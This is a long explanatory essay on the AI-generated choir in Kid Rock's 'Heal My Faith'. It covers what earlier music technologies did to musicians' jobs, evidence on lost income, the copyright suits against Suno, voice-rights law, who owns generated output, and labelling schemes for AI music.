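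In Britain, the Musicians' Union has been more direct about hiring. Queen Mary University of London's *The Musicians Union map*, a chart of how AI affects different kinds of musician, lists a reduced need for session players as a harm. It attributes this to automated orchestral programs and names Spitfire Audio, a company known for sample libraries. So the union's worry about session work began with software that plays recordings of real players, before anyone could generate a whole orchestra from a prompt.

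Some musicians think the technology is meant to replace them. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, co-chair of the Artists Rights Alliance, told WBUR (2026) that musicians' intellectual property "has been consumed in order to replace us". Her claim fits a generated choir better than it fits most uses of Suno, because the choir does the same job on a record as the singers whose recordings trained the model.

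### What drum machines did to drummers

Two well-known drum machines came out in 1980, the Linn LM-1 and the Roland TR-808. The LM-1 was the first to use recordings of real drums. It cost $4,995 and had 18 sounds, but no cymbals, because long sounds needed too much memory. Mix, a magazine for recording engineers, reports that Roger Linn sold only about 500 of them, seemingly all to producers and composers who had hired session players before. According to Mix, the LM-1 put studio drummers "on the endangered species list", and jobs suddenly appeared for people who could program it. In 1982 Linn replaced it with the LinnDrum, which had cymbals and cost $3,000.

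Five hundred machines could replace a lot of drum sessions, since a busy producer might use one on every record. But nobody seems to have published a count of drum sessions before and after 1980, so the size of the loss is unknown. Some purchases also took no work from drummers. According to MusicRadar, the Human League and their producer Martin Rushent used the LM-1 on *Dare* to replace analogue drum machine sounds already on the songs.

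Drummers' own accounts of drum machines are mixed. Fish (2024), in *Bill Bruford*, recalls how alarming the LinnDrum was in the early 1980s because it was compact, reliable and kept perfect time. Max Weinberg, Bruce Springsteen's drummer, suggested to him that children might stop learning the drums if they could get the sound by pushing a button, but they did not stop. MusicRadar reports that Jimmy Jam, who started out as a drummer, took up the machines when many drummers saw them as a threat, and became one of the most successful producers of the decade. A working drummer wrote on the blog Talking Manicdrums (2011) about still getting plenty of work replacing programmed drums with real ones, and reckoned this would last until "artificial intelligence is perfected."

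These are anecdotes, mostly from people who did well or stayed in the business. Session drummers who quit are less likely to write about drumming. The drum machine probably took a good deal of studio work from some drummers without ending the profession, which is a less reassuring answer to Kid Rock's question than he implied.

### The London vote of 1982

British musicians argued about the same problem two years after the LM-1 appeared. In January 1982, the singer Barry Manilow toured the UK with several synthesizer players instead of the orchestra he had brought on an earlier tour. On 23 May, the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union responded with a motion against synthesizers, drum machines and other devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", as quoted by MusicRadar. Members also feared for the orchestras in West End theatres. Retro Synth Ads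 (2020) puts the vote at two to one.

The motion came from one branch of the union and never became the union's policy, although an executive committee passed its own resolution later that year, according to MusicRadar. People often retell this as the union trying to ban the synthesizer, as in the headline of Duxson (2022), *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*. Synthesizer players objected at the time, and in 1983 the American magazine *Keyboard* devoted much of an issue to whether electronic instruments were putting acoustic musicians out of work.

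The London members had better evidence than Maher. Manilow had hired an orchestra for one tour and not for the next, so they could see roughly who had lost work. They were wrong if they thought a ban would help, and perhaps wrong about how far the change would go, but the loss was real, even though the story is usually told as a joke about people who fear technology.

### When cinemas stopped hiring musicians

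The history of silent film offers actual numbers. In the 1920s many cinemas employed musicians to accompany films, and then sound film made them unnecessary. Izod, in *Screen Tests*, gives the counts that the secretary of the union's Glasgow branch kept for Scotland:

| Date | Progress of sound film | Musicians |
|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | 14 cinemas equipped | 70 unemployed |
| About a year later | 27 cinemas still to equip | 480 to 500 unemployed |
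| January 1931 | At most 10 cinemas still with musicians | About two dozen still playing |

Unemployment among these musicians rose about sevenfold in a year. The Great Depression, which began in the same period, must account for some of the increase, but it can't explain why musicians almost disappeared from cinemas that stayed open.

With so many experienced musicians looking for work, the more ruthless managers of cinemas and theatres could push down wages for those still employed. Some of the unemployed tried teaching, but there were fewer pupils, partly because the careers they would have trained for had gone. Izod also suggests that cinemas had earlier hired musicians who would otherwise have lost work as music halls declined. A few years later, there were not enough new jobs to replace the ones lost.

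### How well the comparison fits a choir

Kid Rock's comparison holds in one basic respect, since music generators, like drum machines, are a cheaper and quicker substitute for some recording sessions. Drum machines also gave rise to new work and new music. Four Four (2026) argues that the electronic instruments of the period were poor imitations of players and led to new genres instead. Kid Rock began in hip-hop, which would hardly exist in its present form without the drum machine, so he has good reason to view the machine favorably.

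But that history depended on the machines being bad at imitation. The TR-808 made its sounds with analogue circuits, and its deep, artificial bass drum sounds little like a real one. Producers came to want it for that reason, so a producer who wants an 808 isn't choosing between it and a drummer. Kid Rock asked for Southern Gospel singers, and the result was good to the extent that it sounded like them. A generated choir used this way is a direct substitute for a real one. This song doesn't use generated voices for anything a choir couldn't sing, though people may yet find uses that do.

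The two technologies also differ in how much work they leave for people. Somebody had to program an LM-1, deciding where each beat fell, which created new jobs. A music generator supplies a finished performance. The producer still has to choose between versions and mix the result, but an engineer would have done the mixing anyway, and writing a prompt for a choir hardly counts as a new profession. A generated choir also replaces more people on a song. A drum machine replaces one drummer, while a choir might involve a dozen singers, a contractor and an arranger.

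Drum machines and music generators also differ in how their makers got the sounds. Linn hired his friend Art Wood, a professional session drummer, to record most of the drums on the LM-1. They recorded one drum at a time in Linn's closet, according to Matrixsynth (2025). Wood knew the recordings were for a drum machine, which went on to compete with other drummers. Singers whose recordings are used to train a music generator may not have known about that use or been paid for it.

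Sound film is a closer comparison to generated choirs than the drum machine is, because it also supplied a finished performance. But it affected much more of musicians' work, since a cinema with sound equipment no longer needed musicians at any showing. A generated recording does not replace the singing choirs do in churches, at concerts and on tour. The singers most exposed are those who earn much of their living in studios, while for most members of a gospel choir a recording session is an occasional extra.

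### Evidence on income and hiring

Much of the evidence quoted in this debate consists of forecasts. The best-known came in December 2024 from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. According to Duke University (2025), it forecast that AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a loss of €4 billion a year. MusicRadar adds that AI music would account for about 20% of streaming revenue by then.

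Some reports made the forecast sound more certain than it was. Heise online's *AI study* said that people in the music sector will lose almost a quarter of their income, although the forecast described that revenue only as "at risk". The forecast is also hard to check, because it measures the loss against what creators would have earned without AI, which nobody will observe. If €4 billion is 24% of the total, CISAC expected creators to earn about €16.7 billion in 2028 without AI, and about €12.7 billion with it. Their royalties could rise every year until then and the forecast could still be right. 2028 is still two years away, and even then, songwriters' royalties would be weak evidence of what session singers are paid.

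PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, published a survey of over 2,630 members in January 2026. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports that 79% were worried about competition from AI music, up five points since 2023, and that 76% thought AI could harm creators' livelihoods, up seven points. These increases show that the worry is spreading, but not that anyone has lost a booking, and the members are mostly writers rather than singers for hire.

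Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, a broader British report, claims that harm has already happened. The Independent Society of Musicians published it the same month with Equity and other bodies, using evidence from more than 10,000 people in music, writing, photography, art and performance. It describes reports of lost work and falling income, and finds that one in three creative jobs is at risk. The reports of losses are more useful evidence, since "at risk" is another forecast. The one-in-three figure also covers illustrators and novelists, so it can't be applied to backing singers, whose work is very different.

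The Association of Photographers, also in Britain, asked its estimated 3,000 members whether they had lost work to generative AI. Of the 600 who replied, 58% said they had, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Photographers who had lost work were probably more likely to reply. If none of the other 2,400 had lost any, the true share would be 348 out of 3,000, or about 12%. So lost work is a serious problem for somewhere between a minority of members and most of them. The respondents' income rose by 10% over the same year, so rising average income doesn't prove that nobody is losing commissions.

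Musicians who use AI are much more positive. Moises and Water & Music surveyed 1,021 of them. Among those who earn money from music, 26% said AI had raised their income, fewer than 4% said it had lowered it and 56% reported no change. Moises sells AI tools for musicians, so it has an interest in positive results. More importantly, the survey leaves out people who don't use AI, and they might include many of the singers losing work to it.

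However, 19.7% of the users in the same survey, or about 200 people, said AI had helped them spend less on studio time or session musicians in the past year. This is the closest to direct evidence that AI replaces paid musicians, although it comes from the people who hire them. A producer's saving can be a singer's lost fee, which a survey of producers would not record. But the answer combines musicians with studio time, and someone who now records at home may still be paying the same singers. The survey result also doesn't show how much users saved.

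Berklee's *In Sync* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people who work in music and video, found that 32.7% had published something with AI-generated music as the final audio. But few of these people would otherwise have booked a choir, and the alternative for a short video is often a cheap track from a music library.

Low pay makes any loss of work more serious. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to a 2026 survey of music and the performing arts in Ireland earned less than the living wage, and most relied on freelance work, according to Nialler9's *New report finds 70% of Irish music workers dissatisfied with their jobs* (2026). The survey does not attribute their pay to AI. The reliance on freelance work suggests why official job figures would miss the effect on singers. A freelancer who gets eight bookings instead of twelve is still working and does not count as a redundancy.

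### What one song can show

Kid Rock's AI-generated choir took work from singers only if he would otherwise have hired some. SAG-AFTRA's clause on synthetic voices contains the same condition in its phrase about artists "who would have been engaged". This is hard to prove because the label and the producer know best what they would have done, and they would owe the money.

Without Suno, he might have booked a choir or waited for the singers he wanted, and singers would have had the work. They would not have had it if he had used a sampled choir or left the choir out. If the chance that he would have hired a choir of N singers is p, the expected loss is:

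expected lost bookings = p × N

With 12 singers and a 50% chance, the expected loss is six bookings, or $1,320 at scale. The 50% is only for illustration. For Kid Rock the chance may well be higher, since he could afford to hire singers and was already working with musicians in Nashville. For the songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay, who made a demo on a $15 subscription, the chance was probably close to zero, so the generated musicians took work from almost nobody.

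IBTimes UK reported that the singers he wanted were unavailable, so they lost no work to the generated choir. But other singers might have been hired instead, and less famous groups often get their chance when a producer can't get his first choice. If the first-choice singers were unavailable because they were busy, that is also a small sign that demand for such singers had not collapsed.

Maher was therefore too quick to say that "we put them all out of work", even if he was right about this song. At most, a dozen singers lost an afternoon's pay and whatever the recording might have earned them later. The loss becomes serious only if many producers who would have hired singers use generated choirs instead.

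### How to measure the wider effect

The most useful data would be the number of union recording sessions for backing singers each year from about 2018, before the pandemic and good music generators, to about 2028. SAG-AFTRA should already have much of this, because labels report hours and pay health and retirement contributions for each session. The union would need to separate backing singers from featured artists and large groups from small ones, and publish the totals. Payments into the fund for synthetic voices would give a rough count of those voices, at least at labels that comply.

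Session counts alone could mislead, because cheap generated choirs might lead producers to add choirs to songs that would otherwise have had none. Suppose that 1,000 new songs a year have choirs, 800 of them with hired singers. Later the total rises to 1,500, but only 700 have hired singers. Songs with a choir but no hired singers have increased by 600, from 200 to 800, yet singers have lost only 100 bookings, if demand would otherwise have stayed the same. Counting each of those 600 additional songs as a lost booking would overstate the loss sixfold. Detailed credits on released songs would show how many choirs had no hired singers, for comparison with the session counts.

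Union records would also miss many of the people Maher had in mind, because church choirs and small gospel groups often record without a union contract. Only a survey could reach them. The Finnish Musicians' Union and the UK Musicians' Union have asked their professional performers how AI is affecting their work, with results due in early 2026. Researchers could similarly survey gospel and session singers in Nashville each year about how many bookings they had, how much each booking paid, and whether a client had replaced them with a generated voice. To separate the effect of AI from a general slump in the music business, they could compare the singers' studio bookings with their live ones, which music generators have so far done little to replace.

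## Whose recordings the software learned from, and who owns the result

A singer can object to a generated choir even if nobody lost a booking to it. A music generator can produce convincing gospel voices only because people recorded gospel singing, and the objection is that those people never agreed to have their recordings used to train software and received nothing for it. In a court filing of 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted training its model on "tens of millions" of recordings and taking audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free downloading program, but denied that this was illegal.

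If Suno made the choir on "Heal My Faith", its training data very likely included recordings of gospel choirs and quartets. But Suno hasn't published a list of the recordings it used, and there is no accepted way to trace a generated voice back to the singers whose recordings influenced it.

A common reply is that human singers learn the same way. Gospel singers pick up phrasing and harmony from records, and nobody expects them to pay every singer they have heard. This is a good answer to any claim that singers own a style. It is a weaker answer to concerns about scale, because a person who learns from records can sing in only one choir at a time, while Suno says more than 12 million users have generated music with its software.

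Kid Rock's own recordings may be among those Suno used. His breakthrough album came out on Atlantic, a Warner label that was one of the original plaintiffs against Suno. He has said he wouldn't mind a stranger imitating his voice with AI, which is consistent with his using an AI choir, but he can't give that permission on behalf of gospel singers.

Most singers can't give or refuse permission either. A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition (the words and music) and one in the sound recording. Session singers usually sign their rights in a recording over to the label for a fee. So labels and publishers bring most of the lawsuits, and they could win or sell a licence without asking or paying the singers.

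### Suno's fair use defence

Suno's main defence is fair use, an American exception to copyright that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It describes training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", which leads to a new product that infringes nothing. Judges weigh four factors:

- The purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. Suno says it copied recordings to derive statistics about them. The *Justice v. Suno First Am Complaint* (2025), filed by the country singer Anthony Justice and other independent artists, argues that this ignores the end purpose, which is to make competing music.
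- The nature of the original work. Songs are highly creative, which favours the labels.
- How much the defendant copied. Suno copied whole recordings, but judges have accepted complete copies when the purpose required them, as they did for Google's searchable library of scanned books.
- The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

The fourth factor is probably the most important here. A new gospel choir doesn't replace any particular gospel record, so the labels also argue that large amounts of generated music reduce the value of existing recordings even if none of it copies them, a theory called market dilution.

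Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed in June 2025, in cases about books, over market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works. William Alsup, in a suit against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. He found that training was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated books was not. Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm, but he thought dilution would often defeat a fair use defence. The US Copyright Office had supported the theory in a report that May.

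The labels' case looks stronger than the authors' in one respect, because the labels can now point to companies that pay for training licences, including Suno, and lost licence fees can count as market harm. Suno can answer that this reasoning is circular, since any copier could have offered to pay.

None of this measures the session fees that singers may lose, because those fees are not part of the value of any existing recording. The clearest market harm from a generated choir may be to the makers of sampled choir libraries, whose recordings producers buy for the same purpose.

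British copyright law is less flexible. Its exceptions cover a short list of purposes, such as non-commercial research, private study, criticism and news reporting, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

Suno could win on fair use and still lose over how it obtained the recordings. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes its files hard to download directly. American law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a work, but not the act of bypassing technology that only prevents copying, so the two sides disagree about which kind the cipher is. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court in the independent artists' case rejected Suno's argument on this point, following an earlier decision in the major labels' case. The court found the artists' allegations sufficient for the claim to continue, but the artists still have to prove them.

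### The main cases against Suno

No American court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. Labels owned by the three majors, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* lists some of the outputs they cited, which resembled songs such as "Johnny B. Goode" and "All I Want for Christmas Is You". Some outputs contained recognisable producer tags, the short spoken signatures producers put on their tracks. Suno (2024) replied that its tool was "designed for originality".

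The labels offered these outputs as evidence of what Suno had copied. According to Suno's 2026 filing, the labels don't appear to claim that the outputs themselves infringe their recordings. The case is therefore about what Suno did during training, and a verdict against the company would not by itself make "Heal My Faith" illegal.

Warner settled in November 2025. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that Universal and Sony are the two majors without a deal. Most of the major labels are therefore still suing, but it would be wrong to say that most labels are.

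Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September 2026, covering 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the maximum of $150,000 per recording, Suno would owe about $9 billion. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the damages to $200 per recording, or about $12 million in total.

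Suno asked the court to pause the second suit on 30 October, the day Kid Rock appeared on *Real Time*. It wants the judge to decide fair use first in the original case, which covers 560 recordings. The judge set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could settle fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027, a year later than some reports predicted.

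On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model, offering that model in Germany and producing similar outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3, which also holds a song in compressed form.

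The Munich judges also wrote 30 pages on American fair use and found that it didn't protect Suno, partly because the company had bypassed YouTube's restrictions. American courts don't have to follow their ruling. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages, but according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, the court has not made a final decision on any payment. Suno must first disclose its profits, and it can still appeal.

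The independent artists' case goes further than the major labels' because Justice and the others also say that Suno's outputs copy their songs. In November 2025, Suno replied that the artists hadn't identified outputs substantially similar to any of the eight works at issue, according to MLex's *Suno files reply in support of dismissing US copyright claims* (2025).

Publishers have sued Suno as well. Reservoir sued in October 2026 over 1,050 compositions (PayAuthors, *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions*, 2026). Eight Mile Style, which publishes Eminem's songs, sued in early November, days after Kid Rock's interview. It later added 108 tracks to a claim for $47.7 million (Klein, *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, 2026). Eminem himself did not sue, although some headlines say he did, and a publisher's lawsuit doesn't show what he thinks of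 Suno or of the choir on his friend's song.

### When imitation is legal

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording controls the actual recorded sounds, but anyone may record new sounds that "imitate or simulate" them. Kid Rock could have hired a quartet to reproduce a gospel record exactly without infringing the copyright in the recording, although he would have needed a licence for the song.

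The same rule protects Suno's users if the software computes new sounds. But if a model has memorised part of a recording and reproduces it, the output is harder to call an imitation. That is much less likely with a generated choir singing Kid Rock's own words than with a request for a well-known hit. Section 114(b) doesn't excuse the copies Suno made for training, whatever the outputs sound like.

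A singer has separate rights in a recognisable voice. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and her manager declined. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Ford had permission to use the song, but in 1988 a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product violated California law. Tom Waits later won more than $2 million over an imitation of his voice in a Doritos advertisement.

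Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It protects any voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether the voice is real or simulated. The protection extends beyond advertisements and famous people. The law can also apply to companies that supply software whose primary purpose is unauthorised imitation, though Suno could argue that its software has a much broader purpose.

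Elvis Presley Enterprises is now testing that law in a suit it filed against Suno on 6 November 2026. It presented almost 50 recordings with a voice that it says listeners would recognise as Presley's (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the country songwriter and other musicians have filed a proposed class action against Suno over the use of musicians' identifying attributes. Eight Mile Style also accuses Suno of taking Eminem's voice, but Klein notes that it makes no separate claim for this. A publisher normally holds rights in songs, while the voice belongs to the singer.

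There is no federal equivalent yet. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

None of these rules does much to protect the singers whose recordings the software learned from. Kid Rock has said he asked for Southern Gospel singers, which describes a style, and listeners rarely recognise any one voice when a dozen blend. He would face a risk if he had asked for a famous quartet by name and its bass singer were clearly recognisable in the result, but there is no evidence that he made such a request.

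### Who owns the choir

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that current software doesn't give a user enough control over the output for a prompt alone to make that user its author, even after many revisions. But people keep the rights in any writing or music of their own that remains recognisable in the output. They can also claim creative changes they make to generated material, and creative choices in how they select and arrange it.

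In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his software as the sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI, which is the question that matters for a song like this one.

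Applied to "Heal My Faith", on the assumption that Kid Rock's description of how he made it is accurate, the rules suggest the following:

| Part | Protected? | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics and melody | Yes | Kid Rock and any co-writers, or their publishers |
| Words of Eminem's verse | Yes, as part of the composition | Eminem or his publisher |
| Eminem's recorded performance | Yes | Whichever label the contracts name |
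| Musicians' recorded performances | Yes | Usually the label, or Kid Rock if he funded the album |
| Generated choir | Mostly no | Nobody, apart from any human contribution |
| Finished mix | Yes, without the generated sounds themselves | The label or Kid Rock |

Eminem records for Interscope, which is part of Universal, and labels normally have to approve their artists' guest appearances. Universal may therefore have approved a song whose choir was made with software from the company it is suing, perhaps without knowing about the choir.

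Kid Rock's copyright in the choir depends on what he contributed. If he typed a description and accepted the harmonies that came back, he has no copyright in those voices. If he supplied the words and tune, he still owns those, but not the choir's performance of them. If he sang all the parts himself and uploaded them as a guide, he could claim whatever remains recognisable in the result. If he combined phrases from several generated versions, he might also claim that arrangement. In early 2025 the US Copyright Office registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because its maker had selected and combined many generated pieces.

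Someone could extract the choir from the song and reuse it. If the choir sings Kid Rock's lyrics, he could object to the use of his words and melody. If it only sings "ooh" to chords that the software chose, he might have no claim over it, although traces of the band left in the extracted audio could give him one.

### Registering the song and Suno's terms

Owners of American works must generally register them before suing for infringement. In its guidance, the Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial. The Office's test is whether the material would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it. A choir singing several lines in harmony is substantial enough to require disclosure, though a single held "ah" might not be.

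An applicant registering this recording could claim the lead vocals, the rap, the instrumental performances and the production, and exclude "AI-generated choir vocals". The application should also exclude any generated orchestral passages. A separate application for the words and music wouldn't need an exclusion if people wrote all of them. An applicant who knowingly fails to disclose the AI-generated choir risks losing the registration if the Copyright Office would have refused it had it known.

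Suno's terms can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. In its September 2026 filing, Suno confirmed that free users may only use their outputs for personal, non-commercial purposes. It assigns to paying subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in outputs it owns. If nobody owns the generated voices, the assignment lets subscribers use them commercially but doesn't let them stop others from using them.

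The filing lists Suno's subscriptions at $8 a month for Pro and $24 for Premier, so Kid Rock could easily have bought commercial rights, but it is unclear which plan he used. His rights depend on the terms in force when he generated the choir. Suno may have changed its terms since the filing, because it released a new version of its software eight days later.

### What licensed generators change

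Suno launched that version, v6, on 9 September 2026 and presented it as made in partnership with the music industry. According to *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a summary written by AI agents, the partners were Warner, BMG and Believe. Universal and Sony, however, allege in their second suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

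It is unclear whether the choir on "Heal My Faith" came from Suno's v6, because Kid Rock hasn't said when he made it and may not have used Suno for this song.

Several other companies offer licensed generators. ElevenLabs launched one in August 2025 after deals with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. Klay, a start-up that says it trains only on licensed music, had licensing deals with all three major labels by that November. Udio, which the majors had sued alongside Suno, settled with Universal in October 2025 and then stopped letting users download the songs they generated. Kid Rock couldn't have used a service with that restriction, because a producer has to download a generated choir to put it on an album.

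These deals mostly address the objection of labels and publishers. Warner said that under its Suno deal, artists and songwriters could choose whether AI music used their names, voices and compositions. Stars may have that choice, but it isn't clear that an anonymous session singer on a Warner recording does. The companies haven't published what session singers receive, and the singers may get no separate payment.

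In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over payments from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Backing singers face the same difficulty getting paid, since labels negotiate the deals and hold the money.

Even a fair share might be very small. American law gives backing singers 2.5% of the royalties from digital radio, so the same share is a reasonable guide. Suppose a generator paid $200 million a year to license 20 million recordings:

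- Average per recording: $200 million ÷ 20 million = $10
- Backing singers' share: 2.5% of $10 = $0.25
- Each singer in a choir of 12: $0.25 ÷ 12 = about 2 cents

A singer who had performed on 500 such recordings would receive about $10 a year. Even ten times that would be less than half the $220 each singer would have earned from the two-hour session priced earlier. Licensing can therefore secure owners' consent without replacing much of the income singers might lose.

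Singers have more say when a developer asks them first. In 2024 the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs around Britain to train AI models for *The Call*, an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. The choirs sang from a songbook written for the project, which also set up a trust to give them a say in how others could use the recordings. A developer could do the same with gospel singers in Nashville and pay them for both the session and later use. This would cost far more per recording than downloading from YouTube, but a generator that only sings choir parts might not need tens of millions of recordings.

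## What listeners are told, and whether a gospel choir should be human

Even if a developer paid every singer whose recordings trained its software, listeners could still assume that a generated choir was real. Kid Rock said in two interviews that the choir on "Heal My Faith" was AI-generated, but most people who play the song will not have seen either one. It is unclear whether they could learn this from the song's streaming page, credits or chart listing, and Galiher mentions no such notice.

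There is also little evidence of how listeners reacted to the choir. IBTimes UK mentions criticism of the song from some fans, but much of the early criticism was about Kid Rock and Eminem working together rather than about the choir. The song's early chart results don't show reactions to the choir either, because they came before the broadcast that made it widely known.

The comments under Saving Country Music's article on Joe Nichols give some idea of how disclosing AI use can hurt a musician. One reader appreciated that he admitted using Suno but vowed never to listen to "Say La V" or anything else he releases. Another praised his honesty and wouldn't dismiss his music. A few readers of a site that is hostile to AI don't represent the public, but musicians read such comments too. Nichols lost at least one listener by talking about a demo, while the artists he accused of hiding their use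 of AI lost none.

### The arguments over disclosure

Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* argues for disclosing any music that is even partly made by AI, just as people who upload songs must already flag explicit language. The comparison is good because the explicit flag lets people decide for themselves without banning anything. Listeners can use an AI label the same way, whether they care about singers' pay, training data or religion.

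Listeners have objected before to being misled about who is singing. In November 1990 the Recording Academy took back the pop duo Milli Vanilli's Grammy for best new artist after their producer admitted that other people had sung on their records. American buyers later won the right to partial refunds. Kid Rock did nothing comparable, since he invented no choir and told people what he had done. But the Milli Vanilli case suggests that people can enjoy a recording and still feel cheated when they learn how it was made.

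According to Bird & Bird's *Sound check*, Spotify opposes sorting every song into "AI" or "not AI" because a producer may use AI for only parts of a song. Spotify also worries that artists who use AI for part of their work would be treated unfairly if labels discouraged listening or their songs were removed from recommendations. The law firm Venable (2026) also calls a yes-or-no label too crude for music and would prefer a description of how AI was involved.

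Labelling every use of AI would also make the label useless. Producers routinely use machine learning to remove hiss or split a recording into stems, so nearly every new song might need the label. AI Musicpreneur's *Apple Music AI tagging* warns that honest musicians who report too much could lose recommendations while dishonest ones report nothing.

These are good objections to a crude label, but a specific credit such as "choir vocals generated with Suno" would answer most of them. It takes one line, and listeners who don't care can ignore it. It is harder to know what streaming services would do with the information. If they used it to reduce musicians' income, musicians would have more reason to hide it.

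A sensible rule is to require a credit when listeners would otherwise believe that people had performed the part. Under this rule, a generated choir needs a credit but hiss removal doesn't. A sampled choir is a harder case, because real singers sang every note but never sang this song. Producers have used sample libraries for decades without telling listeners, so anyone who wants a label only for generated choirs has to explain the difference. The best explanation is probably that the singers in a sample library knew what they were recording for.

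### How current labels would classify the song

On 10 July 2026 much of the recording industry announced a voluntary system with two labels. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) lists the backers, which include IFPI itself (the record companies' worldwide trade body), its American counterpart the RIAA, several associations of independent labels, the Grammys and SAG-AFTRA. WIN's *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* gives the definitions with examples:

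- **AI-Generated:** generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". Examples are a generated lead vocal, a generated "key instrumental performance" and music made entirely from prompts.
- **AI-Assisted:** the recording was "created substantially by humans and expresses human creativity", but generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". Humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

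"Heal My Faith" fits the second definition if people played its main instruments. Kid Rock and Eminem perform the lead parts, and the examples of AI-Generated recordings don't include backing vocals. The classification would be less certain if a generated choir sang the melody for most of a gospel song, because the choir would arguably be the lead vocal.

The AI-Assisted label would cover both a song with one generated "ooh" and a song with a generated choir and string section throughout. The system also leaves out lyrics and composition for now. If a human singer and band recorded words and a tune that software wrote, the recording would need no label, while Kid Rock's song, which he says people wrote, would need one.

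Writing about "Say La V", Saving Country Music asked whether a song that began as a Suno demo counts as AI-assisted. The same limit probably answers that question, because the released recording contains no generated sound if musicians re-recorded every part. One reader thought that was reasonable, since nobody expects liner notes to credit the people who played on a demo.

The proposed icons are an upper-case "AI" for generated songs and a lower-case "ai" for assisted ones, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here*. Someone glancing at a phone could easily confuse the two. In July the backers said only that the labels would be available "in the near future", so streaming services may not have adopted them by the time the album came out three months later.

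Apple Music introduced its own transparency tags in 2026. Separate tags cover the recording, the composition, the artwork and the music video, and a release can carry several. The recording tag applies when AI generated a "material portion" of the sound, a phrase that AI Musicpreneur criticises for having no clear boundary. A choir singing whole lines would probably count as material. Apple's tags cover more kinds of AI use than the industry labels do, but the recording tag doesn't distinguish a song with a generated choir from one generated throughout.

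Apple depends on record labels and distributors to report AI use. TechYes' *Apple music ai transparency tags launch* quotes Apple's newsletter as saying that they "must take an active role", and Bird & Bird report that Apple intends to make disclosure compulsory eventually. Spotify is working with DDEX, which sets data standards for the music business, on credits that can specify whether AI was used for vocals, instruments or post-production. These credits would suit "Heal My Faith" best because they could tell listeners that the generated part was vocal, but they also depend on the label to report it.

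Deezer, a French streaming service, runs detection software instead of waiting for reports. It tags albums and songs only when it finds them to be 100% AI-generated, and keeps those songs out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists (Deezer, 2025). Billboard uses the same software to identify AI songs on its charts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*, but does not necessarily exclude them. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act that DW describes as AI from the instruments to the image, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart. Sweden's official chart was stricter, and in January 2026 it barred a popular song for being mainly AI-generated. Its rule against mainly AI-generated songs would still have allowed a song with a generated choir.

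Since 2023, Grammy rules have allowed only human creators to win, and the human contribution must be "meaningful and more than de minimis" in whatever the category rewards. A songwriting award therefore requires human writing, and a performance award requires human performance. "Heal My Faith" should qualify for either, but its AI-generated choir could not win an award for choral singing.

| System | Test | Likely result for "Heal My Faith" |
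|---|---|---|
| Industry labels | How much of the recording AI generated | AI-Assisted |
| Apple Music | Whether AI generated a "material portion" | Recording tag |
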